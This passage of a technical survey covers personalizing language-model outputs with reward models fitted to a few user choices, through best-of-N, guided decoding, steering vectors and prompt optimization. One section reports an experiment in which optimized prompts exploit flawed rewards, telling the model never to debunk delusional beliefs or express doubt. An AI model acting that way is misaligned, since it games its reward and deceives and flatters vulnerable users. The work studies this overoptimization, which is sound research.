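If scores are normally distributed with standard deviation s, tilting raises the average score by λs standard deviations and gives the tilted distribution a KL divergence of λ²s²/2 nats from the original. Steering strength therefore depends as much on the spread of the user's fitted rewards as on λ.

Two users who want exactly the same thing can have fitted weights that point in the same direction but differ in length, say 1 for the first user and 4 for the second. If the features are independent standard normal variables, as in the earlier linear example, these lengths are also the standard deviations of the two proxies. At λ = 1, the first user gets answers that score one standard deviation above average, with a KL divergence of 0.5 nats from the unsteered distribution, while the second gets answers four standard deviations above average,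 with a divergence of 8 nats. Best-of-N would need about 18,000 candidates to raise the average score by four standard deviations.

Suppose also that both users dislike extremes as much as in the earlier example, and that the system has eight features and ten choices, so the cosine between the estimated and true directions is 0.69. If tilting raises the average score by μ standard deviations, the average true reward is 0.69μ − 0.15μ².

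| λ | True reward, weights of length 1 | True reward, weights of length 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.78 | −4.08 |

An operator who tuned λ on the first user would settle near 2.3, which would give very poor results for the second user, whose best value is about 0.6. Best-of-64 gives both users 0.91 because their proxies rank the candidates identically. Soft best-of-64 also limits the harm to the second user. It can make an answer at most 64 times as likely, so its divergence cannot exceed log 64, or 4.2 nats.

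A fourfold difference is quite possible with ten choices, because only the penalty limits the length of the weights when the choices are perfectly consistent. In the earlier brevity example, with a weak penalty, a user who always picked the shorter answer got more than three times the weight of one who picked it eight times out of ten. The length also grows with the number of choices. With a penalty of 1, ten consistent choices give a weight of 1.6 and sixty give 3.0, so a fixed λ would steer the same user almost twice as hard after sixty choices as after ten.

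The length of the weight vector does contain some information. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a nearly indifferent user has a short weight vector, and it makes sense to steer her less. But a user who clicks carelessly also gets a short one, even if she cares a lot. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) multiply the reward difference in the choice probability by a separate consistency parameter. Choices reveal only the product of this parameter and the weights, so they have to assume that the parameter is known and the same for every user.

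If an operator divides each user's proxy by its standard deviation over a sample of the model's answers, all users get the same amount of steering at a given λ, even those with weak preferences.

### Guiding the model token by token

Reward-guided decoding applies the proxy while the model is still writing. At each step, it takes the k tokens that the model considers most likely and gives each candidate token v the score

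log π₀(v | x, y_<t) + λ r(x, y_<t v)

where y_<t is the answer so far and y_<t v is the same text with v added. The system then picks the token with the highest score, or samples a token with probabilities based on the scores. This needs only one pass through the answer, although the system has to evaluate the reward for k fragments at every token.

*T-POP* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a variant of this score with a reward network fitted to one user's choices. GPT-4o simulated users who wanted creative, verbose, concise or uplifting answers, and a separate reward model trained on pooled data scored the results. Alignment with the user's preference improved sharply when the weight on the reward rose from 0 to 0.1, peaked at 1, and declined at 2 and 5. Qu and colleagues call the decline reward hacking and attribute it to a loss of coherence. The best weight depends on the scale of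 the rewards the network learned, so 1 may not suit another network or penalty.

The proxy also has to score partial answers during decoding, although the user compared only whole ones. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that a Bradley-Terry reward trained only on full answers may assign arbitrary values to partial ones, because the training loss contains no partial answers. For example, a reward function that gives every partial answer zero and every full answer its correct reward fits the data perfectly. With this function, the user's preferences would not guide the decoder until the last token.

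A real network will give a fragment of an answer some score, but not necessarily a sensible one. A proxy that measures brevity will rate every fragment as brief, while one that measures whether an answer names its sources may give no credit until the first source appears. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) notes that a promising fragment may also score badly just because it stops in the middle of a word.

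The tilting formula shows what the decoder should add instead. To sample from the tilted distribution one token at a time, it would need to replace λ r(x, y_<t v) with

log E[exp(λ r(x, y))]

where the average runs over all the ways in which the original model might complete the answer after v. A fragment's value therefore depends on where it is likely to lead. Some methods estimate this by writing out full answers for each token, which, according to *GenARM* (2024), makes inference much more expensive.

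Rashid and colleagues instead train the reward on fragments, giving the opening of each answer the same label as the whole answer. With unlimited data, the difference between two fragments' rewards reflects how likely the first is to become the preferred answer. For one user, this would turn ten comparisons of 200-token answers into 2,000 comparisons of fragments, but these would add no information about what she likes because they would all come from the same ten choices.

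Rezk and colleagues had to modify PReF so it could score single, often unfinished answers. They say that scoring unfinished answers is a known source of error, but doubt that this fully explains why guided decoding did poorly in their tests, since a reward trained at the token level also fell short.

### Reaching answers that no pool would contain

Selecting piece by piece moves an answer much further than selecting whole answers. Mayrink Verdun and colleagues find that best-of-N on whole answers becomes inefficient as answers get longer, in a simplified case where an answer's reward is the average of independent rewards for its parts.

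Suppose an answer has twenty sentences, each with an independent standard normal proxy score, and its total score is their sum. Choosing the best of 64 whole answers (best-of-64) raises the total by 2.34 standard deviations. Choosing the best of 64 versions of each sentence in turn generates the same amount of text but raises the total by 10.5 standard deviations. With only four versions of each sentence, the gain is still 4.6 standard deviations, more than best-of-N achieves with 100,000 whole answers. Sentences in real text depend on one another, so the effect there would be smaller.

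This efficiency is the whole appeal of stepwise guidance when the reward is perfect. But a reward estimated from ten choices between ordinary answers has no evidence behind it for answers this far from ordinary. A user's dislike of extremes may hardly matter at two standard deviations and still dominate their preferences at ten.

Methods that follow the reward's gradient can go further still, because they don't need the model to propose the output first. The clearest evidence comes from image generation, though it involves fine-tuning with pooled rewards rather than steering at inference time. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how accurately four reward models predicted human preferences between images, then trained an image generator to maximize the least accurate one, CLIP. The last two columns show how the average scores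 changed after 200 and 400 training steps.

| Reward model | Accuracy on human choices | After 200 steps | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (optimized) | 60.3% | +3.40% | +7.27% |
| ICT | 87.6% | +0.26% | +6.16% |
| HPS | 72.9% | −0.08% | −2.78% |
| HP | 88.5% | −0.05% | −4.38% |

The two models whose scores fell measure human preference, while CLIP and ICT mainly measure how well an image matches its prompt. The images therefore matched their prompts better but probably became less attractive, though the decline was barely visible after 200 steps. Ba and colleagues argue that weak reward models are more prone to hacking because they respond to superficial features. This run is consistent with that view but doesn't prove it, since optimizing a strong model on its own might also lower the other models' scores.

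### Personal steering vectors

Activation steering changes the model's internal state while it writes. At a chosen layer, the system replaces the hidden state h, a list of several thousand numbers, with

h + γΔ

where Δ is a direction associated with the user's preference and γ is the strength. The model then continues as usual, so this costs little more than ordinary writing.

Some methods derive Δ much as one would fit a reward. *Steerable Chatbots* (2025) trains a logistic regression to separate hidden states for examples on opposite sides of a preference, then uses its coefficients as the steering vector. If a user's estimated reward were a weighted sum of the numbers in h, with weights w, then adding γw to h would follow the gradient directly. This would raise the estimated reward by γ‖w‖² however large γ was, so the proxy could not be used to detect when steering had gone too far. The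 length of w also matters here, unless the system rescales the vector.

The main difficulty is the number of dimensions. In the earlier linear example, ten choices were nearly useless for finding a direction among 4,096 features. Real hidden states vary mostly along far fewer directions, which should help, but a vector fitted to only ten choices would still be very noisy. The method in *Steerable Chatbots* avoids this problem by deriving the direction for each preference from many examples written by GPT-4o. An adjustable strength then amplifies, dampens or reverses the preference.

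Du and colleagues use texts from the user's history instead of comparisons. For each past query and response, they run the model once with context relevant to the user and once with irrelevant context, and take the difference between the hidden states. Because the query and response stay the same, the difference can't come from their content. For a new query, the system averages the difference vectors from the most similar past queries. The method reduces one source of error, but the user's history may be unrepresentative, an operator still has to choose the layer and steering strength, and no step scores the finished answer.

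### Optimizing a prompt against the proxy

A system can also change the model's instructions instead of the model itself, most simply by choosing from a short list of prompts. Puech and colleagues gave a tutoring system six teaching styles, and simulated students chose between two styles on each of 24 questions. The system learned from both earlier students and the current one. Compared with showing random pairs of styles, it reduced avoidable loss by 44–48%. Because there are only six styles, all written by people in advance, a flawed estimate can give a student the wrong style but not a bizarre one.

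An open-ended search over prompts has no such limit. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) used GEPA, a method in which one language model reads another's answers and their rewards, then proposes a revised system prompt. GEPA keeps the revision if it raises the average reward, and repeats the process many times.

They built three tasks with deliberately flawed proxies. In the first, users asked about delusional ideas, and the proxy rewarded agreement whenever a user's history showed high trust in AI. In the second, the model had to link two words through a chain of common phrases and then criticize its own answer, but honest criticism made the grader more likely to reject the chain. The third used multiple-choice questions, half of which came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer that the proxy counted as correct. The table gives results for the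 highest-scoring prompts, with rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column covers only cases where the model could exploit the flaw.

| Task | Proxy reward | True reward | Answers exploiting the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional ideas | 0.83 | 0.46 | 92% |
| Word chains | 0.63 | 0.24 | 92% |
| Misleading hints (six kinds) | 0.86–0.90 | 0.38–0.40 | 94–100% |

The winning prompts described the exploits in plain words. The word-chain prompt included an instruction to call every link valid and never express doubt. The prompt for delusional ideas had the model sort users into believers and skeptics, and included a ban on debunking anything a believer thought.

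Biddulph and Carroll then had a language model delete the passages that described the exploit. This raised the true reward and reduced the rate of exploitation, but it lowered the proxy reward, so an operator who watched only the proxy would have thought the edit made things worse. In one prompt for delusional ideas, the edit left only the instructions for skeptical users, so the model sympathetically told everyone that the evidence was lacking.

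The experiment made the flaws easier to find and remove than usual. In the runs used for the deletion test, the optimizer was instructed to look for exploits, and the model that edited the prompts was told which exploit to delete. The proxies also contained planted flaws, unlike a reward fitted to one user's clicks. A prompt optimized for such a reward might include an instruction to keep every answer under thirty words. An outside editor couldn't tell whether the user wanted this or whether it was an accident of her ten comparisons, but the user could read the instruction and delete it if she didn't want it.

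GEPA writes prompts in ordinary language, but other prompt optimization methods search over individual tokens or follow gradients, and can produce effective prompts that no one can interpret. Even with GEPA, Biddulph and Carroll found a few prompts that caused the exploit indirectly, without describing it.

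## What tests of personalized rewards have found

Researchers usually score a personalized reward by its accuracy, the share of a user's held-out choices that it predicts correctly. Accuracy matters only if optimizing a more accurate reward gives the user better answers. Rezk and colleagues tested whether it does in reward-guided decoding, using LoRe, PReF, PAL, VPL and some simpler methods on three datasets.

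| Dataset | Task | Training users (choices each) | New users (choices each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | Summaries of Reddit posts | 10 (2,097) | 31 (100) |
| PRISM | Conversations with chatbots | 1,232 (22.1) | 139 (14.5) |
| Pref-LaMP | Titles for research abstracts | 485 (48.8) | 126 (49.2) |

The new users in PRISM come closest to someone who answers ten questions.

### From ranking answers to guiding a decoder

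A decoder combines the reward with the model's own token scores, so Rezk and colleagues defined policy accuracy to test the combined score. For each held-out pair, they add up this score over each answer's tokens and count the pair as correct if the answer the user chose has the higher total. The decoder generates no text in this test, so policy accuracy doesn't show whether it would write a good answer.

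The table gives results on TL;DR for the smallest and largest language models, with 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Reward accuracy | Policy accuracy, 135M | Policy accuracy, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | 82.6 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| Separate network per user | 76.8 | 50.0 | 55.1 |
| One reward for everybody | 73.7 | 58.8 | 60.3 |
| VPL | 68.7 | 59.8 | 60.7 |
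| PReF | 65.3 | 46.7 | 49.7 |
| Unsteered model | – | 62.0 | 64.6 |

LoRe was the only method that beat the unsteered model at any size. PAL had the most accurate reward, at 87%, but it doesn't support this kind of decoding.

Across methods, Kendall's rank correlation between reward accuracy and policy accuracy was between 0.08 and 0.31. This correlation is the share of method pairs that the two measures rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. At 0.08, the method with the more accurate reward also has the more accurate policy in only 54% of pairs. However, the comparison covers just eight methods, and the correlation between two unrelated rankings of eight items has a standard deviation of 0.29. The results are therefore consistent with either no relationship or a moderate one.

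The comparison with the unsteered model may also be somewhat unfair. In Rezk and colleagues' formulas, the unsteered score is an average log probability per token, while the guided scores are sums. Log probabilities are negative, so sums tend to be lower for longer answers. TL;DR users differ mainly in the summary length they prefer, so this difference in scoring could lower the guided scores for reasons unrelated to the reward.

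On PRISM, no personalized reward was more accurate than a single reward for everybody. The shared reward was more accurate than PReF, the best personalized reward, by 3.6 percentage points in the main test and by 1.8 on the full test set. The main test used one pair per user, so each figure has a sampling error of about four points. The rank correlation with policy accuracy was again low, at 0.17 to 0.29. LoRe was originally reported to have a large gain on PRISM, but Cai and colleagues did not find it when they repeated the experiment. Rezk and colleagues attribute the reported gain to a known problem in how LoRe's released code prepares the dataset.

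### Comparing outputs with what the user wrote

To test whether guided outputs suit the user, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP from researchers' abstracts and titles. The system writes a title for an abstract, and ROUGE-1 measures how many words that title shares with the author's. The reward is trained on comparisons in which the chosen answer is the author's title and the rejected one is another researcher's title for a similar abstract.

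These comparisons are less personal than they look, because the rejected title belongs to a different paper and so usually fits the abstract less well, regardless of anyone's taste. The shared reward predicted 85% of these choices without using the author's identity, while PReF predicted 51% and VPL 44%.

Reward accuracy barely affected the titles' scores. With a 7-billion-parameter language model, LoRe's reward was 66% accurate and the shared reward 85%, but their titles scored 45.97 and 45.96. The unsteered model scored 45.46. Scores for these two rewards and a third, which averages separate networks, were within 0.05 points of one another at all four model sizes. Rewards that disagree on so many pairs would be unlikely to produce such similar scores if they had much influence on the wording. The guidance was probably very weak, perhaps because Rezk and colleagues chose the steering strength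 λ partly for high ROUGE-1 and fluent text. If the guidance was that weak, these runs provide little evidence about what strong optimization would do.

Putting examples in the prompt worked better than reward guidance for the two larger models. The system retrieves relevant earlier abstracts and titles, eight in the main test, and shows them to the model before it writes. This scored 48.9 with the 7-billion-parameter model, 2.9 points above the best reward-guided method. The lead was 1.7 points at 3 billion parameters, but at the two smaller sizes the retrieved examples scored about 1.5 points below the best reward-guided method. Randomly chosen examples scored 47.4 with the largest model, which was also higher than every reward-guided method.

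Rezk and colleagues recommend using retrieved examples with models of at least 3 billion parameters. That advice is sound when the system has text the user wrote. A new user who has only clicked on AI-written answers gives the model less to imitate, because the answer she preferred may still be far from what she would have written.

### When a reward judges its own outputs

Many studies of guided decoding report a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the steered answer to an unsteered one. If the judge is the same reward that steered the model, a high win rate shows that the optimization worked but not that the answers improved. Rezk and colleagues calculated such win rates for their Pref-LaMP titles. The table compares these win rates with the change in ROUGE-1 from the unsteered model, at 7 billion parameters.

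| Reward | Win rate by its own score | Change in ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| One reward for everybody | 99.9% | +0.5 |
| GenARM (shared, scores single tokens) | 99.8% | −0.3 |
| LoRe, trained in alternating steps | 96.3% | −4.4 |
| Shared reward averaged over tokens | 84.4% | −6.6 |
| LoRe | 73.7% | +0.5 |
| PReF | 55.5% | +0.4 |
| VPL | 48.4% | −7.9 |

GenARM improved nearly every title by its own score, but its titles were slightly further from the ones the authors wrote. Across methods, the rank correlation between win rate and ROUGE-1 was slightly negative at every model size. Some of the large losses varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 14 points for VPL, so unstable training may explain them just as well as overoptimization does.

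*Privacy Without Regret* (2026) points out that best-of-N's win rate against the original model is N/(N + 1) when judged by the same proxy reward used to select the answer, while its loss in true reward can grow with N. Suppose a model generates 64 candidates and one extra answer. Each of the 65 answers is equally likely to have the highest proxy reward, even if the proxy assigns scores at random, so the best of the 64 candidates beats the extra answer 64 times out of 65, or 98.5% of the time.

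A separate language model makes a more independent judge, but Rezk and colleagues object that it is still a learned stand-in for the user. Puech and colleagues tested such a stand-in by having a model play a student with a written profile and compare two tutoring answers. Two of the researchers judged the same 204 pairs on the students' behalf. The model agreed with one researcher on 74% of the pairs and with the other on 73%, while the researchers agreed with each other on 69.6%. The model was therefore about as good as a person at guessing a student's preferences from a profile. The students were fictional, so nobody could check the guesses against the students' own choices.

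### Selecting from up to 64 candidates

Ma and colleagues tested best-of-N, an alternative to guided decoding. The four general reward models in their experiment recovered little of the gain that perfect selection would have achieved. The table shows how much of that gain the best of the four recovered at N = 64 on each of the nine datasets. A negative figure means the selected text scored below a single unselected sample.

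| Task | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| News headlines, paper titles, tweets | 4%, 2%, 8% |
| Explaining Amazon, Yelp and Google recommendations | 23%, 6%, 11% |
| Questions on art, lifestyle and society | −5%, −5%, 0% |

Other general reward models did worse as the pool of candidates grew. Going from one candidate to 64, selecting with InternLM2-Reward lowered ROUGE-L by 0.038 on paper titles and 0.025 on tweets, where the best selectors scored around 0.4. If word overlap is a fair measure of true reward, this is overoptimization in the strict sense. However, these reward models learned from large pooled datasets.

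The results on the three question-answering datasets need particular caution. Users wrote the reference headlines, titles and tweets, but Gemini 3 Flash wrote the reference answers for these datasets to meet each user's stated criteria. Ma and colleagues took the answers from Personalized RewardBench, a benchmark described below. Overlap with these answers may reflect Gemini's phrasing as much as the user's preferences.

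Ma and colleagues then trained their own selector, a small network with 2.8 million parameters. It predicts a candidate's score from the language model's internal states for the prompt, the user's profile and the candidate. It beat the best general reward model on all nine datasets, by 0.010 to 0.048, and its advantage grew with N.

Part of this success comes from the choice of test. The small network was trained to predict ROUGE-L, the same metric used to score its selections, while the general reward models were trained to predict people's preferences. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned one of those reward models on the same ROUGE-L scores, it outperformed the small network on every dataset. The general models therefore did worse largely because they were trained to predict something else.

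As a check, Ma and colleagues scored the same selections with BLEU, another measure of word overlap. The small network still came first on all nine datasets. ROUGE-L and BLEU give the same candidate the top score in only 12–37% of pools, so the network must have learned more than the quirks of one measure. But both compare a candidate with the same reference, and neither measures whether a user would prefer the selected text.

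### Rewards fitted to each user's own comparisons

The same work includes one of the few best-of-N tests of rewards fitted to individual users. The test uses the recommendation datasets, where a model explains why a product or place would suit someone. For each user, Ma and colleagues set aside up to eight past interactions, paired the candidate explanations for each one, and treated the candidate with the higher ROUGE-L in each pair as the user's choice. They fitted PAL, PReF and LoRe to these pairs and gave the same pairs to VPL's encoder. Each method then selected from the same 64 candidates for a new interaction.

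| Selector | Amazon | Yelp | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, no comparisons from the user | 0.264 | 0.191 | 0.169 |
| VPL | 0.263 | 0.192 | 0.170 |
| PAL | 0.260 | 0.190 | 0.161 |
| PReF | 0.260 | 0.179 | 0.153 |
| LoRe | 0.250 | 0.180 | 0.154 |
| Language model judging by a persona | 0.196 | 0.169 | 0.138 |

The persona judge captured only 1–2% of the possible gain, so its picks scored about the same as random ones. All four fitted rewards did better at N = 64. By this measure, a search of that size using a reward based on a handful of past interactions need not leave the user worse off on average.

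But the part of the rewards fitted to each user contributed almost nothing. When Ma and colleagues gave each user someone else's fitted parameters, the scores changed by at most 0.0008. Nearly all the gain came from what the methods had learned about users in general. Ma and colleagues explain that the model had already seen the user's profile when it wrote the candidates, so the pool was personalized before selection began. The artificial labels may be another reason, since they are based on overlap with a reference rather than on a taste the user expressed.

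This also limits what the test can show about scarce data. If replacing a user's weights with a stranger's makes no difference, errors in those weights make no difference either. A user whose choices did determine the winner would benefit more from good weights and be harmed more by bad ones.

The experiment also helps explain why Rezk and colleagues saw such small gains. Ma and colleagues used their small network both to guide decoding and to select finished answers. On short texts and questions, guided decoding helped about as much as choosing from two to four candidates, and on recommendations it helped less. A reward that works well for selecting finished answers may therefore do little to improve guided decoding.

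### Whether accuracy on a benchmark predicts the result

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), by much the same group of researchers, is a benchmark for identifying rewards that will work well once a system optimizes them. It contains 2,830 questions, each from a different user and paired with a list of points that a good answer should cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that addressed these points and another that avoided them. Human annotators gave the first kind of answer an average score of about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the user's criteria, and the second kind about 1.5. They also rated the second kind slightly lower for general quality, at 4.3 to 4.7 against 4.9 to 5.0.

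The best reward model tested picked the right answer 75.9% of the time in its best subject area. It wasn't given the user's profile, so it succeeded by favoring qualities that most people want. When given the user's actual criteria, Gemini 3 Flash was right at least 97.8% of the time. Adding the user's past questions to the input made general reward models less accurate.

Ma, Gao and colleagues then used six general reward models to steer a language model with 500 million parameters. They tried best-of-16 and PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, which they ran without a penalty for moving away from the original model. A larger language model scored the outputs against each user's criteria. The table gives averages over three subject areas.

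| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Score with best-of-16 | Score with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |
| Unsteered model | – | 0.136 | 0.136 |

Spearman's rank correlation between the reward models' accuracy on the benchmark and the final score was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Both were higher than for two earlier benchmarks, but with six models, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be unlikely to arise by chance. The correlations also depend heavily on InternLM2 1.8B, which had the lowest accuracy but the second-best results. Without it, they would be 0.70 and 0.90. The benchmark may well be useful, but six reward models are too few to tell.

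Stronger optimization widened the gap between good and bad reward models. With best-of-16, all six improved on the unsteered model. With PPO, two of them lowered the average score below the unsteered model's, and seven of the 18 combinations of reward model and subject area scored below the unsteered model. PPO with InternLM2 20B scored 0.007 on questions about art, compared with 0.123 for the unsteered model. The two best reward models produced much larger gains with PPO than with best-of-16. Benchmark results did not reliably predict which reward models would do well under PPO.

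### Ignoring the user or knowing too little about her

A decline like this can have at least two causes. Steering toward a reward that ignores the user may produce answers that please most people but not her. A reward fitted to her choices may overrate some answers because ten choices left its weights uncertain. More choices from her would help only in the second case.

The clearest declines measured so far came from general reward models, which had no parameters for the individual user. Some did worse with larger pools, and some harmed the model under PPO. For rewards fitted to a single user, the best evidence is the decline that Qu and colleagues saw with simulated users when the weight on the reward was too large. But they blamed a loss of coherence, which could happen however many choices the user had made. Cai and colleagues warn that limited and narrow feedback can make personalized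 rewards easier to exploit. The theory supports them, but nobody seems to have measured how much of a decline comes from having few choices.

A study of image generation separates the two causes better. Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, trained a predictor on about 50,000 new ratings of AI-generated images and two existing sets of ratings of artworks and photographs, then used it to optimize prompts for particular people. In their user study, participants preferred images optimized for them to images from existing methods and to images optimized for other people. A general improvement in quality would have benefited the images optimized for other people too, so the second preference shows that the system had learned something about the individual. But the people who supplied the new ratings judged an average of 365 images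 each, far more than ten.

The two quantities that matter here are the number of choices and the strength of the search. Three studies compare results across different numbers of choices:

- Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, grouped 631 real users of an image generator by how many comparisons they had supplied. For users with 31 to 60, a personalized reward predicted 77% of held-out choices, against 69% for a version with the same weights for everyone. The groups measure prediction and not the quality of optimized images.
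- Lee and colleagues grouped best-of-N win rates by the number of comparisons each user had supplied, but different groups contain different people.
- *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) had people judge selections made after fewer and after more questions.

Shenfeld and colleagues had volunteers judge answers personalized to them, but always after each volunteer had made 15 choices. No published study appears to vary both the number of choices and N and ask the same users to judge the results.

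### The missing experiment

Such an experiment would be fairly simple. Each participant would make 40 choices, and the system would fit separate rewards to the first 5, 10, 20 and all 40. For each new prompt, the model would generate a single pool of 256 candidates. The system would then select the candidate that scores highest under each reward among the first 4, 16, 64 and all 256. The participant would compare some of these winners with each other and with a randomly chosen candidate, without knowing which is which.

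Two further rewards would be used to select from the same pools: a shared reward with no information about the participant, and a reward fitted to the same number of choices by a different participant. The second reward has similar estimation errors but reflects the wrong person's tastes.

If outputs selected with the shared reward get worse as N grows, but outputs selected with the participant's own reward don't, the problem is that the shared reward doesn't account for her preferences. If outputs selected with her own reward also get worse, but the decline starts at a larger N when that reward is estimated from 40 choices instead of 10, scarce data are at least partly responsible. A decline that starts at the same N regardless of the number of choices would suggest that the base reward functions don't capture something she cares about. If a stranger's reward does as well as her own, as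 in the recommendation test, her choices aren't affecting the selection enough for the experiment to answer the question.

If users prefer the winner from 16 candidates to the winner from 64 in 55% of cases, an experiment needs about 800 judgments to have an 80% chance of detecting this. The two winners are the same answer a quarter of the time, so collecting those judgments takes about 1,050 prompts. Repeating the comparison for all four numbers of choices takes about 4,200 prompts, or 21 for each of 200 participants. With the 40 initial choices, each person makes about 60 decisions for this one comparison. This is a reasonable amount to ask, since the image study *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* (2026) ran 50 rounds with a single user.

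The average alone would hide the few users whose fitted reward favors answers they like less. With 21 judgments per person, the experiment could estimate how widely users differ, but reliably identifying who was harmed would take many more. A simulation could estimate the number needed in advance, because a fixed gold reward can score any number of answers for each simulated user.

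## Measuring uncertainty about the user and penalizing it

A system can use a user's ten choices to estimate both the user's weights and how far off each weight might be. It can then lower the score of any candidate whose reward depends on uncertain weights. This pessimism is meant to counter the optimizer's curse by making it harder for a candidate to win just because its reward is overestimated.

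### From ten choices to a mean and a standard deviation

In PReF, the fitted weights λ̂ maximize the log probability of the user's choices minus a penalty of (β/2)‖λ‖². If this quantity falls steeply on either side of its peak, the choices determine the weights precisely. The Hessian, its matrix of second derivatives, measures the steepness. With the sign reversed, it is

H = Σ_s p_s(1 − p_s) d_s d_sᵀ + βI

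Here d_s is again the base scores of the chosen answer minus those of the rejected one, p_s is the fitted probability of the choice she made, and I is the identity matrix. A comparison adds information only along the direction in which its two answers differ, and adds the most when the fitted probability is near 50%. The penalty, which acts as a prior, adds β in every direction.

The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior over the weights with a normal distribution that has mean λ̂ and covariance H⁻¹. Let φ be a candidate's base scores minus the average scores of the model's answers to the same prompt. The candidate's reward then has mean λ̂·φ and standard deviation √(φᵀH⁻¹φ). Without a reference point such as this average, the standard deviation would be arbitrary, because comparisons reveal only differences in reward.

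The approximation can be poor when the user is perfectly consistent. The earlier user, for example, picked the shorter answer in all ten pairs. With β = 1, the weight on brevity is 1.6 and its standard deviation is 0.65, which implies a 0.6% chance that she prefers longer answers. The exact posterior gives 0.2%. With β = 0.02, the weight is 4.7 and the standard deviation is 3.0, which implies a 6% chance, but the exact figure is about 0.003%. Her choices nearly rule out negative weights but barely constrain the size of a positive one, which a symmetric distribution can't represent. With only eight weights, sampling from the exact posterior is a practical alternative.

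Shenfeld and colleagues already compute H for PReF, but they use it to choose the next pair to show the user. They select answers by estimated reward alone.

### The pessimistic score

The pessimistic score of a candidate is its mean minus κ standard deviations:

λ̂·φ − κ√(φᵀH⁻¹φ)

If the posterior is right and κ = 1, the user's true reward has an 84% chance of exceeding this score. The score is also the lowest reward the candidate gets under any weights within κ standard deviations of the estimate.

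Suppose there are two base functions, brevity and formality, and β = 1. Eight of the user's ten pairs differ by one unit of brevity, and she picks the shorter answer in seven of them. The other two differ by one unit of formality, and she picks the more formal answer both times. The diagonal entries of H are 2.53 and 1.45, and the off-diagonal entries are zero because no pair differs in both qualities. Her weight is 1.06 on brevity (standard deviation 0.63) and 0.67 on formality (standard deviation 0.83). The table shows the scores of three candidate answers to her next prompt.

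| Candidate | Brevity, formality | Mean | Standard deviation | Score, κ = 0.5 | Score, κ = 1 | Score, κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very formal | 0.5, 1.5 | 1.54 | 1.29 | 0.90 | 0.26 | −1.03 |
| Short | 1.2, 0.2 | 1.41 | 0.77 | 1.02 | 0.63 | −0.14 |
| Average | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a penalty, the very formal answer scores highest. Once κ exceeds 0.26, the short answer scores highest, because the user has said more about brevity than about formality. Above 1.82, the average answer scores highest and personalization stops.

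An operator has to tune κ on data from earlier users, because theory gives little guidance on its value. Shenfeld and colleagues derive a region that contains the true weights with any desired probability, but the version they can compute grows exponentially with the number of base functions. With eight base functions, the exponential factor alone is about 3,000. This doesn't affect their method, which only needs to find the most uncertain pair, but a κ that large would reject all but the most ordinary candidates.

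### Which answers the penalty favors

If the weights are equally uncertain in all directions, with standard deviation s, the score becomes

λ̂·φ − κs‖φ‖

The penalty then depends only on how far a candidate is from average. It doesn't change the order of equally extreme candidates and otherwise favors the less extreme ones, so it carries no information about which qualities the user likes.

Even this preference for moderation has limits, because doubling φ doubles both terms. If a candidate has a positive score, one that is twice as extreme in the same direction scores twice as high. Subtracting a multiple of the variance works differently, because doubling φ quadruples the variance. In the earlier example of a user who dislikes extremes, the proxy lacked a term equal to −0.15 times the squared length of the features. A variance penalty has exactly this form when uncertainty is equal in every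 direction, so with the right κ it would remove the decline in true reward, but only by coincidence. After a thousand choices the penalty would nearly vanish, although the user would still dislike extremes just as much.

When the uncertainty is unequal, the penalty favors qualities the system has asked about. If none of the ten pairs differed in formality, the fitted weight on formality is zero and its standard deviation is still the prior's. The penalty then lowers the scores of answers that are either more or less formal than average. A user who cares a lot about formality therefore gets neutral answers because of which pairs she was shown.

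The uncertainty also depends on how the answers in each pair differ. Suppose that in all ten pairs, one answer was a unit shorter and a unit more formal, and she always picked it. The estimated reward for such an answer has a standard deviation of 0.83. For an answer that is a unit shorter but a unit less formal, the standard deviation is 1.41, because her choices don't show how much she values each quality separately. Pessimism is most useful in cases like this because it discourages combinations that the user has never judged.

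### Variational Reward Factorization

Lee and colleagues built Variational Reward Factorization (VRF) around uncertainty about the user, but it uses that uncertainty differently. For each of the user's comparisons, a language model produces internal states for the chosen and the rejected answer. A small network turns their mean and their difference into a normal distribution over a 64-dimensional space of preferences, with a mean μ_i and a standard deviation σ_i in each dimension. VRF multiplies these distributions together to get one distribution for the user:

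1/σ_u² = Σ_i 1/σ_i²  and  μ_u = σ_u² Σ_i μ_i/σ_i²

Comparisons with a small σ_i therefore count for more, and σ_u shrinks with every comparison. It shrinks by the same amount whether or not the comparisons agree, because each σ_i depends only on its own pair. Lee and colleagues want σ_u to reflect both scarce data and varied tastes. The formula accounts for scarce data directly, but it can reflect varied tastes only if the network learns to recognize individual comparisons typical of users with such tastes.

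Each base reward function also has a normal distribution in this space, with mean μ_k and standard deviation σ_k. VRF compares the user with each of them by the squared Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the probability of one distribution to turn it into the other. For these distributions, it is

(‖μ_u − μ_k‖² + ‖σ_u − σ_k‖²)/64

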